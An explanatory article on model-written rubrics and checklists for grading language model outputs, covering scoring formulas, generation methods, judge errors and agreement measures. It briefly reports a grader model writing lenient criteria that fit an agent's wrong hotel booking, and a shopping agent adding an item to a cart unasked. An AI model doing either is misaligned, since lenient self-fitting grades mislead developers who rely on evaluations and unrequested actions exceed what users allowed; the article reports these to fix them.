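# Model-generated rubrics and checklists for grading model outputs

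## What a model-written rubric is and how it produces a grade

Developers of language models often have to grade responses that have no answer key, such as a legal memo, a clinical note, or a change to a large program. Reading every response by hand is slow, so they commonly give the job to another language model, called the judge. In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the prompt and gives one overall verdict, such as a mark out of ten for a single response or a choice between two. A rubric splits that verdict into a list of criteria, which are often weighted. The judge decides whether the response meets each one, and a fixed formula turns those decisions into a grade. A rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions is also called a checklist.

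The idea of a rubric comes from schools. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from educational assessment. Holistic rubrics give a single overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics break quality down into minimal yes/no statements. Most model-written rubrics in recent work are atomic.

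According to Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, separate verdicts reduce halo effects, in which a judge's good impression of one quality, such as fluent prose, influences its view of another. They also let a developer see which criteria a judge applies unreliably and which ones a response failed. But separate verdicts are not always more accurate than direct comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators who compared responses directly put the better one first in 66.9% of judgments. Rubric scores from human annotators did so in only 54.2%, with ties counted as half. The difference was in the same direction for all eight judge models in the study.

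### From prompt to score

A model, the rubric writer, reads the prompt and writes criteria, each weighted by importance. It may also get material such as a reference answer or example responses. The judge then checks each response against the criteria, and ordinary code adds up the verdicts.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, used model-written rubrics to grade bug fixes. Their rubric writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explored a software repository as it stood before a fix and wrote down what any correct fix would have to do. The median rubric had ten criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. The judge, GPT-5.4, received the problem statement, a proposed patch and the text of all the criteria in one call. It did not receive the weights, in case they swayed its verdicts. Other designs have the judge grade one criterion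 at a time. Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives one criterion and the response but not the original prompt, which works only if each criterion contains everything the judge needs.

Tkachenko and colleagues write the score as

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only.

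In an invented example, a user asks how to store leftover cooked rice safely. The rubric writer produces four criteria, and the judge returns these verdicts on a response.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate the rice within two hours of cooking | 5 | met |
| Says how many days the rice keeps in the fridge | 3 | not met |
| Says to reheat the rice until it is steaming hot | 3 | met |
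| Stays under 150 words | 1 | met |

The response earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 of 12 points, so its score is 0.75.

If the response also said that rice left on the counter overnight is safe again once reheated, its score would still be 0.75. That claim is false, and a reader who believed it could fall ill, because bacteria in warm rice produce a toxin that survives heating. But the response would still give the two-hour rule, say to reheat thoroughly and be short, so all four verdicts would stay the same. The judge would not have made a mistake by giving this score. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prints a judge prompt with the instruction to "only consider the criteria listed in the rubric", and a judge that follows it has to ignore the false claim even if it recognises the error.

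A negative criterion could catch it. Suppose the rubric also included "Says that reheating makes rice safe after a night at room temperature" with a weight of −5. For a negative criterion, $v_k = 1$ means that the response has the flaw. Here the numerator drops to 4, the denominator stays at 12, and the score falls to 0.33. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts chose weights between −10 and 10. One of their negative criteria is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls negative criteria pitfalls and recommends them for frequent or high-risk errors, and the pipeline in *ARES* (2026) requires rubrics to include both positive and negative criteria.

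If penalties push the sum below zero, Rao and Callison-Burch set the score to 0. When a rubric has only negative criteria, the formula has no denominator, so they start the score at 1 and subtract the share of the penalty weight that the response incurs.

The rubric writer has to foresee the false sentence to write the negative criterion. A broader criterion, such as "Makes no false claims about food safety", avoids this problem, but the judge then has to know which claims are false.

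The formula also lets a response offset a failed criterion by meeting others. A response that left out the two-hour rule but met the other three criteria would still get 7/12, or 0.58. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that criteria contribute independently and linearly. A score is meaningful only relative to the rubric that produced it. As Gerek and colleagues explain, a score of 0.8 estimates that a patch satisfies 80% of the rubric's requirements, by weight, not that it has an 80% chance of working. When they had the rubric writer produce three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics.

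### One prompt or many, person or model

The rice rubric is instance-specific, meaning it fits only one prompt. A rubric can also cover a whole type of task. Medicine has had rubrics of this kind for some time, for example the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a fixed set of rating scales for any clinical note. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed scales obscure the errors that matter for a particular patient, and they had clinicians write separate rubrics for 823 cases. Case-specific rubrics are more precise, but somebody has to write a new one for every case.

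People can write the rubric. For PRBench, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, and independent experts who checked the criteria reached 93.9% agreement that they were valid. Researchers use human-written rubrics like these as a good but imperfect standard for generated ones. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry part of another benchmark after finding vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision in its expert rubrics.

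A rubric can also be partly human-written and partly generated. In *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics and experts refined them. An expert who starts from a draft may not notice what it leaves out, so it is worth checking how a "human" rubric was written before treating it as independent of models.

### Why have a model write the criteria

People use models to write rubrics mostly because experts are expensive. Annotation for *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, cost about $154,000 for 872 tasks, or roughly $177 a task, including reference answers. At that rate, rubrics for 10,000 training prompts would cost nearly $1.8 million.

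Shah and colleagues put the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50 and that of a generated one at $0.02. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the clinicians' figure covers reviewing the case, ranking sample notes and checking that the finished rubric scored the best note above the worst, while the generated rubrics went through no such check. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the note-writing tool being evaluated. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. Gerek and colleagues' rubric writer has to explore a whole repository, yet its median cost is only $0.25 per task, and judging a patch against the resulting rubric costs half a cent.

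The other reason is that people may not know what to check, though the evidence for this is thinner. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues the point with an invented spreadsheet task, which is to add a column of totals to one sheet and leave the other sheets alone. An obvious rubric would check that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. Under that rubric, an attempt that fills the column with formulas scores the same as one that pastes in the numbers as constants, which won't update if the data changes. The need for formulas is easy to overlook until you see the two attempts side by side.

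A model can produce and compare many attempts cheaply, which an expert cannot. This is a reason to look at responses before writing criteria, whether a model or a person writes them, but it doesn't show that a model will notice things an expert would miss.

### Three ways a grade can go wrong

The rice response can get a misleading grade for three reasons. A needed criterion may be missing, as with the overnight rice. A criterion may be wrong or irrelevant. If the rubric required advice on freezing, for example, a good answer about the fridge would lose marks. Or the judge may misapply a sound criterion, for instance by accepting "it keeps for a while" as a number of days.

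Gerek and colleagues give a statistical version of this. They treat the rubric as a sample from the full set of requirements that a maintainer who knows the repository would set for a task. Missing requirements and criteria that do not belong are sampling errors, and wrong verdicts are rating errors. The two sampling errors should be treated separately, though, because a missing criterion lets a flaw go unpenalized, so that unequal responses tie, while a wrong criterion penalizes good responses or rewards something worthless. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists them separately as "Missing Criteria" and "Misaligned/Rigid". Longer rubrics tend to have fewer missing criteria but more wrong ones, since every added criterion is another chance to include a bad one.

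Scores alone make it hard to tell which error has occurred. Gerek and colleagues scored the 500 reference patches in their benchmark, which were the fixes the projects had adopted, and the average was 0.814. Each lost point could mean that the rubric demanded something unnecessary, that the fix had a real shortcoming, or that the judge was wrong. The test also could not detect requirements missing from the rubric, because a patch cannot lose points for failing them.

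Researchers can test the parts of the pipeline separately by holding one fixed and varying another. When Gerek and colleagues repeated the judging with the same rubric, a patch's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.020. When they regenerated the rubric, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. So in their setup, the choice of criteria is less stable than the judging. But a consistent rubric writer can still be wrong, because it may leave out the same requirement every time.

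*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same judge model-generated criteria first and then human-written ones, so any improvement comes from the criteria. The mistakes that remain are largely the judge's, except where the right preference is itself debatable. In one such mistake, a judge using a sound human-written rubric noted that a response failed a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

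Some faults are hard to assign to either the rubric or the judge. In the spreadsheet task, a third attempt restyles a header on a sheet that it should have left alone. The criterion doesn't specify whether restyling counts as changing the sheet, so the verdict depends on which model is judging. It makes sense to count this as a fault of the rubric, since the vague criterion is what makes the judge look unreliable.

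### How researchers measure agreement

The most common measure is preference accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the judge picks the same response as a person did. With a rubric, the judge picks the response with the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Tkachenko and colleagues count only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10, and call the result selective preference accuracy. Because this leaves out close calls, their figures are not directly comparable with plain preference accuracy.

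For more than two responses, researchers use rank correlation to compare a generated rubric with a human-written one. They order the same responses by their scores under each rubric, then measure how similar the two orders are. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both run from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.4 means that the two rubrics put 70% of pairs of responses in the same order.

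Researchers can also compare the criteria in generated and human-written rubrics directly, without using grades. Rubric recall is the share of human-written criteria that a generated rubric also contains. Zhang and colleagues report both recall and what they call the hallucination rate, the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the human-written rubric, though an unmatched criterion may be a valid point that the annotators left out.

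Preference accuracy and rank correlation depend only on the order of responses, which limits their use for detecting criteria missing from a rubric. If one kind of false statement decides the preference in 2 pairs out of 100, a rubric with no criterion for it loses at most two points of accuracy, and a modest improvement on other pairs will offset the loss. If every response to the rice prompt contained the sentence about overnight rice, a criterion against it would lower all the scores equally and change neither measure.

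## How a model is made to write criteria

A model that writes a rubric from only a question about leftover rice has to predict what mistakes the answers will contain. If its prompt also includes a few answers, it can use some of those mistakes to write the criteria. Developers have tried adding many other kinds of material, including reference answers, rubrics for similar questions, and good and bad responses to compare, and the criteria vary with the material provided.

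Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements published methods, sort ways of writing checklists into five types.

| Type | One checklist for each | How the writer arrives at its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | prompt | Turns the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, into questions in one step |
| Contrastive | prompt | Compares better and worse responses to the prompt |
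| Deductive | dataset | Breaks down broad dimensions of quality that experts have defined |
| Inductive | dataset | Generalizes from reviewers' comments |
| Interactive | dataset | Draws on people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate |

Two methods of the same type can still start from different material. TICK and RocketEval, for example, are both direct, but only RocketEval gives the writer a reference answer. The difference matters because a criterion can only come from something in the writer's prompt or something the model learned in training. (Some developers also train the writer on human preferences, or have it split broad criteria recursively into narrower ones.)

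### The prompt alone

The simplest design is TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), whose instruction Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reuse in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* The model analyzes the user's prompt and lists yes/no questions, phrased so that "yes" always means success. The questions can cover what the prompt asks for or "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". They should be precise, reuse the prompt's wording where possible, and usually number between two and eight. GPT-4o wrote about five on average. Cook and colleagues also gave the model worked examples but didn't specify them in their paper, so Furuhashi and colleagues left them out.

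In one test prompt, the user wanted a more professional version of an email requesting a day off. The resulting checklist included "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?", which restates the request. It also included a question about whether the subject line was appropriate, which the user had not mentioned but would probably care about.

Small changes to the instruction can produce quite different criteria. Furuhashi and colleagues compared TICK's instruction with five alternatives: a plain baseline, two versions that changed the number of questions, one in which the writer rated and revised its own draft, and one in which the writer was told to consider possible answers. When the task was to differentiate 2x² + 5x, the baseline produced a question about whether the response had applied the power rule correctly to 2x². The last version produced one about whether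 the response had simplified the derivative to 4x + 5. A weak judge can answer the second question more easily, since it only has to compare two expressions. But the rubric now contains the writer's own solution, so if that solution were wrong, correct responses would lose marks.

None of the six methods was consistently best. When judges chose between two responses, TICK's instruction was most accurate for three of the eight judge models, and considering possible answers was most accurate for two. When judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, TICK's instruction was not the best for any of them. Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that developers should match the method to the judge and the task. Some of the variation may be noise, as the rating test used only 250 responses to 50 prompts.

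For *WildBench*, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) combined the output of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. They used two models to reduce the bias of relying on one, and then reviewed the checklists by hand. In one task, a user wants a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. Of the six questions the paper prints for this task, five restate the request and the sixth is about whether the essay has a clear and logical structure. One question requires "factual and empirical data", but none requires the judge to check whether the figures are correct, so an essay with invented statistics might well pass.

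WildBench's judge reads the checklist and then gives an overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up the answers to these questions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.925 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses, and 0.905 when the checklists were removed. This difference is small, and it concerns the ranking of whole models (14 in the main comparison), so it is weak evidence of how well the checklists grade a single response.

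A writer that sees only the task can also invent requirements. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the development of a grader for agents that operate a web browser. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then songs by the artists on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, event links and Spotify URLs, so agents that had done everything the user wanted still lost points. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria and now forbid the writer to grade on information the user did not request.

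That rule suits web tasks, where the user has usually said what they want, but it would work badly for the rice question. The user didn't ask for a warning about rice left out overnight, so a rubric limited to explicit requests wouldn't include one. TICK's instruction allows sensible criteria that the user never stated, but it also allows phantom ones.

### Broad dimensions that people choose

People can also decide what counts as quality and have the model fill in the details, as in *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2024). The method starts from high-level criteria such as the fluency of a summary. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), it then breaks these criteria into questions, diversifies the questions, and filters them. Accounts differ on how much of this the model does. Furuhashi and colleagues describe the original checklists as manually created, while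 Zhou and Tan describe a model turning the experts' dimensions into questions. Either way, the result is one checklist for a whole type of task.

CheckEval raised the average agreement between different judge models by 0.45. Narrow questions leave judges less room to interpret a word like "fluency" in their own way. But judges that agree can still grade inaccurately, since they can all give the same answer to an irrelevant question.

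Zhou and Tan compared scores from shared checklists with expert ratings of 100 news summaries. They tested their version of CheckEval and an interactive method, with GPT-5 mini as the writer and GPT-5 as the judge. Pearson correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across the two methods and four dimensions of quality. Both methods did worst on relevance. A likely reason is that relevance depends on which facts matter in a particular article, and a checklist shared by all articles can't include them.

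However, writing a new checklist for each case is not always better than sharing one across cases. Zhou and Tan also graded 100 replies that authors had written to the reviewers of their papers at a machine learning conference. The rank correlation with the reviewer's rating was 0.27 for a deductive checklist, 0.25 for direct ones, 0.22 for contrastive ones and 0.19 for an inductive one. All four correlations are weak, which is unsurprising because the rating also depends on the paper itself. Only the two shared checklists, deductive and inductive, significantly predicted whether a reviewer would change the rating after reading the reply.

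### Rubrics for similar prompts

If experts have already written rubrics for some prompts, the model writing new rubrics can use them as examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) does this with HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. For each new conversation, the system finds the 20 most similar ones in a training set and adds them, with their rubrics, to the model's prompt. The model, Qwen3-14B, has to respond as a "physician-annotator" and produce both positive and negative criteria with points.

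Dhole and Agichtein compared six ways of generating a rubric. For each of 300 prompts, a judge scored one human-written response twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. They then measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| What the writer had | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Randomly chosen example rubrics | 0.466 | 0.397 |
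| Rubrics for similar prompts, with reasoning | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Rubrics for similar prompts, without reasoning | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1.000 | 0.366 |

The correlations range from 0.33 to 0.55, so even the best generated rubrics agree only moderately with the physicians' rubrics. The test also has only one response per prompt, so the correlation measures whether the two rubrics give high scores on the same prompts. It doesn't measure whether they would give the higher score to the same response when comparing several responses to one prompt.

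The average score for the prompt-only rubrics is below zero, which is strange for responses that people wrote with care. One of the printed rubrics suggests an explanation. In its prompt, the user is in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric assigns −4 points to "Does not downplay the urgency of complications in a resource-limited setting". Negative weights should go to flaws, but this criterion describes good behavior, so a judge that applies it literally will take points away from a good response. All five negative criteria in the rubric have this fault. Their weights add up to −17 and the positive weights to 17, so a response that did everything right would score zero.

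With retrieved examples, the writer made this mistake in one of its five negative criteria, and a perfect response would score 47/57, or 0.82. If the mistake is common in the prompt-only rubrics, the writer is partly learning from the examples how to use minus signs, and it could learn that almost as well from random examples. The averages fit this explanation, since random examples brought the score close to the physicians' 0.366. With reasoning switched on, choosing similar examples instead of random ones raised the correlation only from 0.466 to 0.495. The best result, 0.545, came with reasoning switched off, but no run tested random examples in that setting for comparison.

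Retrieval did improve the rubrics' content. By an automatic measure of similarity, rubric recall rose from 44% to 59%, and the share of unmatched criteria fell from 56% to 42%. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, the retrieval-based rubrics covered 98% of the physicians' criteria. In the labor example, neither generated rubric includes the physicians' penalty for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor could not perform on themselves.

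The retrieval-based rubrics were also more repetitive. In the same example, one criterion awards 10 points for advising an urgent transfer and another deducts 10 for failing to emphasize it, so a response is penalized twice for a single omission. Rosset and colleagues had a related problem with criteria that depend on each other. If a rubric requires an agent to identify a neighborhood and then search for hotels there, an agent that gets the neighborhood wrong fails both criteria. They solved this by judging each step based on what the agent had found up to that point.

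Retrieval also needs expert rubrics from the same field. It can apply the work of a few physicians to many more prompts, but someone still has to pay them to write the first rubrics.

### A reference answer

A reference answer gives the model writing the checklist facts about the particular prompt. *RocketEval* (Wei et al., 2025) uses checklists to reduce the cost of grading, and in Zhou and Tan's version of the method, the model writing the checklist sees both the prompt and a reference response. A small model then answers the checklist questions, and the system reweights them to fit existing annotations. With Gemma-2-2B as the judge, RocketEval reached a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences, comparable to GPT-4o, and cut costs more than fiftyfold. Because of the reweighting, this result can't be attributed to the written questions alone.

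The most elaborate construction is in *RubricHub*, a set of about 110,000 prompts with generated rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who built it, argue that writers with only the prompt suffer from "rubric drift", meaning that their criteria become generic, invented or unrelated to real responses. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. The writer receives the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles, for example that each criterion should test one thing and rest on observable evidence. It produces 3 to 25 criteria with weights from 0 to 10. The instruction calls the reference "authoritative context, not content to be copied".
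2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write candidate rubrics, and a model merges them. It may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, so a check on spelling and a check on grammar stay separate. If the weights differ, the higher one stands.
3. A model compares two of the best responses and adds stricter criteria that should separate them. "Is the code correct?" might become a demand that the code handle an edge case in linear time.

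In writing and medicine, the finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt. Even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones Li and colleagues trained, scores only about 0.6. They take this as evidence that the rubrics leave strong models room to improve. They may be right, but scores would also be low if the rubrics included criteria that a good response doesn't need to meet.

One of their printed examples shows how this could happen. A patient asks why their foot turns red when they put it on the floor after ankle surgery. The rubric sensibly gives 10 points for explaining the role of gravity and 10 for listing warning signs. It also gives 6 points for saying that a cast weakens the muscle pump and stiffens the blood vessels. A doctor could answer this patient well without mentioning either effect, and the criterion reads like a detail from one particular explanation. In *Open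 Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the more general objection that many pipelines end up describing an ideal answer in the style of a reference. This works in fields with firm standards but less well for open-ended tasks, where the right trade-offs depend on context.

Li and colleagues tested the pipeline's stages by training the same 14-billion-parameter model against rubrics from progressively longer versions of the pipeline. With rubrics from a single model and no reference answer, the trained model scored 60.9 on HealthBench. The score rose to 63.8 with the reference answer and the principles added, to 65.0 with rubrics merged from several models, and to 66.2 with the stricter criteria. Scores on a second medical benchmark rose at the same steps, from 71.7 to 79.5 overall. The reference answer and the principles were added together, so their effects can't be separated.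 The test is also indirect, because a rubric can be useful for training without containing the criteria an expert would choose.

### Contrasting responses

A reference shows the writer one good answer, but not how responses go wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) developed a candidate-based method that does show this, as part of their work on reinforcement learning with checklists. As Zhou and Tan describe it, the system first generates responses of varying quality, usually with weaker models. The writer then compares the good and bad responses and derives criteria that tell them apart, each weighted by importance. If a developer already has pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the writer can use those instead.

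The table below gives an invented example of how this might change the rice checklist. Suppose the contrastive writer sees three candidate responses. The first is good. The second tells the user to let the pot cool completely on the stove before putting it away. The third says reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter.

| From the prompt alone | From contrasting responses |
|---|---|
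| Does the response say how soon to refrigerate the rice? | Does the response advise using shallow containers so that the rice cools faster? |
| Does it say how long the rice keeps? | Does it avoid telling the user to leave the pot out until it is cold? |
| Does it explain how to reheat the rice? | Does it avoid claiming that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter? |

The contrastive checklist catches the false claim about overnight rice, which the prompt-only checklist misses, but it has no question about how long the rice keeps. If all three candidates covered that point, comparing them would give the writer no reason to include it, and a later response that omitted it would lose no points. The comparison would also miss the false claim if none of the candidates made it, or if all of them did.

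Zhou and Tan compared TICK with a contrastive pipeline on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgments. Neither method used a reference answer. With TICK, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. With the contrastive pipeline, the figures were 70, 16 and 14. If ties count as half, preference accuracy was 82.5% for TICK and 77% for the contrastive pipeline. A sample of 100 pairs is too small to show that TICK is better, but there was no sign in this test that the extra work of generating and comparing candidates improved accuracy.

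Jia and colleagues go further and write new criteria for every pair of responses that they want to compare. A fixed guideline, which they call a meta-rubric, tells the model which principles to prioritize and which failures are unacceptable. The model first lists the differences in meaning between the two responses and then writes weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion $k$, the judge compares the responses and gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better). Code outside the judge then computes

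$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is again the weight. A positive $s$ means that the first response wins. Their reason for doing this is that nobody can know in advance which qualities will separate two particular responses.

### Separating writing from scoring

Showing responses to the model that writes the criteria makes the criteria more concrete, but including the response being graded is risky. Early versions of Rosset and colleagues' grader wrote the rubric and scored the agent's work in a single call. The model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy, or to describe what the agent had done instead of what the task required. If an agent had booked the wrong hotel, for instance, the rubric might require only a completed booking. The agent would then get a high score, and the criteria would make that score look justified.

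Rosset and colleagues now use one model call to write the rubric from the task alone and a separate call to score the agent's actions against it. They say that this removed the problem. They also estimate that better rubric design accounted for about half of the improvement in their grader's agreement with people, but that estimate covers several changes to the rubrics, and they give no separate figure for splitting the calls.

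Candidate-based generation can keep the same separation if the candidates don't include the response under test. The pairwise method of Jia and colleagues can't, because the model that writes the criteria has to read both responses. It has some protection against bias, because the guideline is fixed and the model isn't told which response people preferred. Being lenient to both responses would also have no effect, since only the difference between them counts. The model could still be biased toward one response from the start and choose criteria on which that response wins. But the method beat specially trained reward models and judges on four benchmarks, so reading the responses under test does not ruin the criteria in every setting.

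Separating the writing of criteria from grading also has a drawback, because some requirements depend on what happens during the task. A user might ask an agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has run out. The shop's stock isn't known when the criteria are written, so Rosset and colleagues have the model write a conditional criterion for each case. Once the agent has finished, the grader checks which condition held and drops the other criterion from both the points earned and the points available.

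Other events are too unexpected for even a conditional criterion to cover. In one task, an agent was asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and it also put the sensor in the shopping cart. No reasonable rubric for comparing shipping options would have mentioned the cart. Rosset and colleagues therefore added a final check that reads the full record of the agent's actions and looks for unrequested side effects. This check sees the work being graded, but it can only add penalties, so it can't make the grade more lenient.

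## How a judge applies the criteria and where it errs

A good rubric produces a fair grade only if the judge applies it correctly, and with a long rubric the judge must reach dozens of verdicts on one response. The grade also depends on how many criteria the developer gives the judge at once, what else the judge sees, whether it grades one response or compares two, and whether other judges also vote.

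### Setting up the grading

A judge that gets one criterion at a time keeps its verdicts separate, but it has to reread the response for each one. This adds little to the cost of grading a short response, but it becomes expensive when the judge has to reread a long record of an agent's work. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared graders on investment-banking tasks with about 100 criteria each. One grader, Autorubric, sends the judge the full record of the agent's work with every criterion. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, grading a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the run.

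Judging several criteria in one call is cheaper, but it can make the judge much less accurate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on 2,458 human-written criteria. Each criterion came with a research report or a record of a coding agent's work, and people had labeled whether the output met it. Judges were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that are not, so guessing gets 50%. On the reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), judging two to four criteria per call mostly changed scores by a few points in either direction. On the coding records, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, so the exact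 figures are rough, but losses this large and consistent are unlikely to be noise.

Dücker and colleagues found almost no such loss with Gandalf, a grading agent they built that can open the files it is grading. Its F1 score for detecting unmet criteria, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4. Going from 64 criteria per session to 4 raised the cost of grading all 24 tasks from about $10 to $72. A likely reason F1 held steady is that Gandalf can look up the evidence for each criterion in turn, whereas the judges in the other study had to answer everything from one long text.

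A judge's error rate also depends on what it can inspect. Dücker and colleagues also graded personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion might be whether the agent really sent a message. A grader given only text extracted from the changed files got 21.8% of verdicts wrong. Autorubric, which read the record of the agent's actions, got 7.6% wrong, and Gandalf 5.3%. On the banking tasks, the same three graders were much closer, at 10.3%, 11.1% and 9.2%, because the files contained most of the evidence. On those tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about a single stated figure but on about 16% of those about visual presentation.

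Developers also choose whether to show the judge the user's prompt. If they leave it out, as Tkachenko and colleagues do, the criteria must be self-contained. But a judge that sees the prompt may grade against it instead of the criterion. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed a response in English because the user had written in English. Peng and colleagues showed every judge the task context, so we can't tell from their results whether hiding it would prevent more errors than it caused.

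A judge can grade each response separately or compare two. A comparison can pick up differences that yes/no verdicts miss, which may be why annotators in JudgmentBench did better with comparisons. But judges tend to favor a response because of its position, so careful developers run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) did this and counted contradictory results as ties. A comparison also usually leaves the judge to turn the criteria into an overall preference.

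### Mistakes with sound criteria

In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that judges made errors at that last step even with human-written rubrics. They describe four patterns of error and give an example of each, but don't report how often each occurs.

1. The judge treats a binding requirement as a soft one. In the earlier example of a response that won on its explanation, the user needed a complete replacement for a function that positions planets, and the response supplied only a patch.
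2. The judge substitutes its own weights. A prompt called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One response was a screenplay with an invented player, and the other had a real player in a college setting and wasn't a screenplay. Both failed an essential requirement, but the judge counted criteria and chose the screenplay because it met four out of five.
3. The judge invents a tie-breaker. Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the judge preferred one for fitting "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.
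4. The judge is reluctant to reject. A user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into another query language, which isn't feasible. The rubric implied that a response should at least provide a working converter for some queries. Neither did, and the judge picked the one that compiled, although its conversion logic consisted only of comments.

Adding up the verdicts in code would prevent some of these errors. The judge could no longer use the explanation to excuse the planet patch, and the two answers about water would tie. But a response that failed an essential requirement could still make up for it by meeting other criteria, unless the developer gave that requirement a very large weight or capped the score of any response that failed it.

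The judge can also get an individual verdict wrong. In Peng and colleagues' study, the best balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 89.4% on coding, from GPT-5.4. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a trained person. (The comparison slightly favors the people, since their own answers helped to determine those labels.)

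Peng and colleagues read through the errors of frontier models and found two main kinds. One is partial satisfaction, where the judge accepts incomplete evidence. A criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its use of an F-test and its finding on industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. The other is adding requirements. One answer met a criterion by describing a GitHub filter that blocks code matching public repositories, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary safeguard.

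Telling the judge to be stricter or more flexible may not fix these errors. In the coding tests, a strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. More specific instructions seem safer. For medical criteria, Pombal and colleagues told the judge that items after "such as" are examples, so a response needn't include them all. They also gave it two worked examples of how to judge negative criteria.

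### Whether different judges make the same mistakes

Three of the strongest judges in Peng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made quite different errors. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. Replacing one judge with another of similar accuracy can therefore change which responses lose points.

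If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either made, two judges with these error rates and unrelated errors would overlap by roughly 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. These overlaps are therefore several times higher than chance would produce, although most errors are still made by only one judge.

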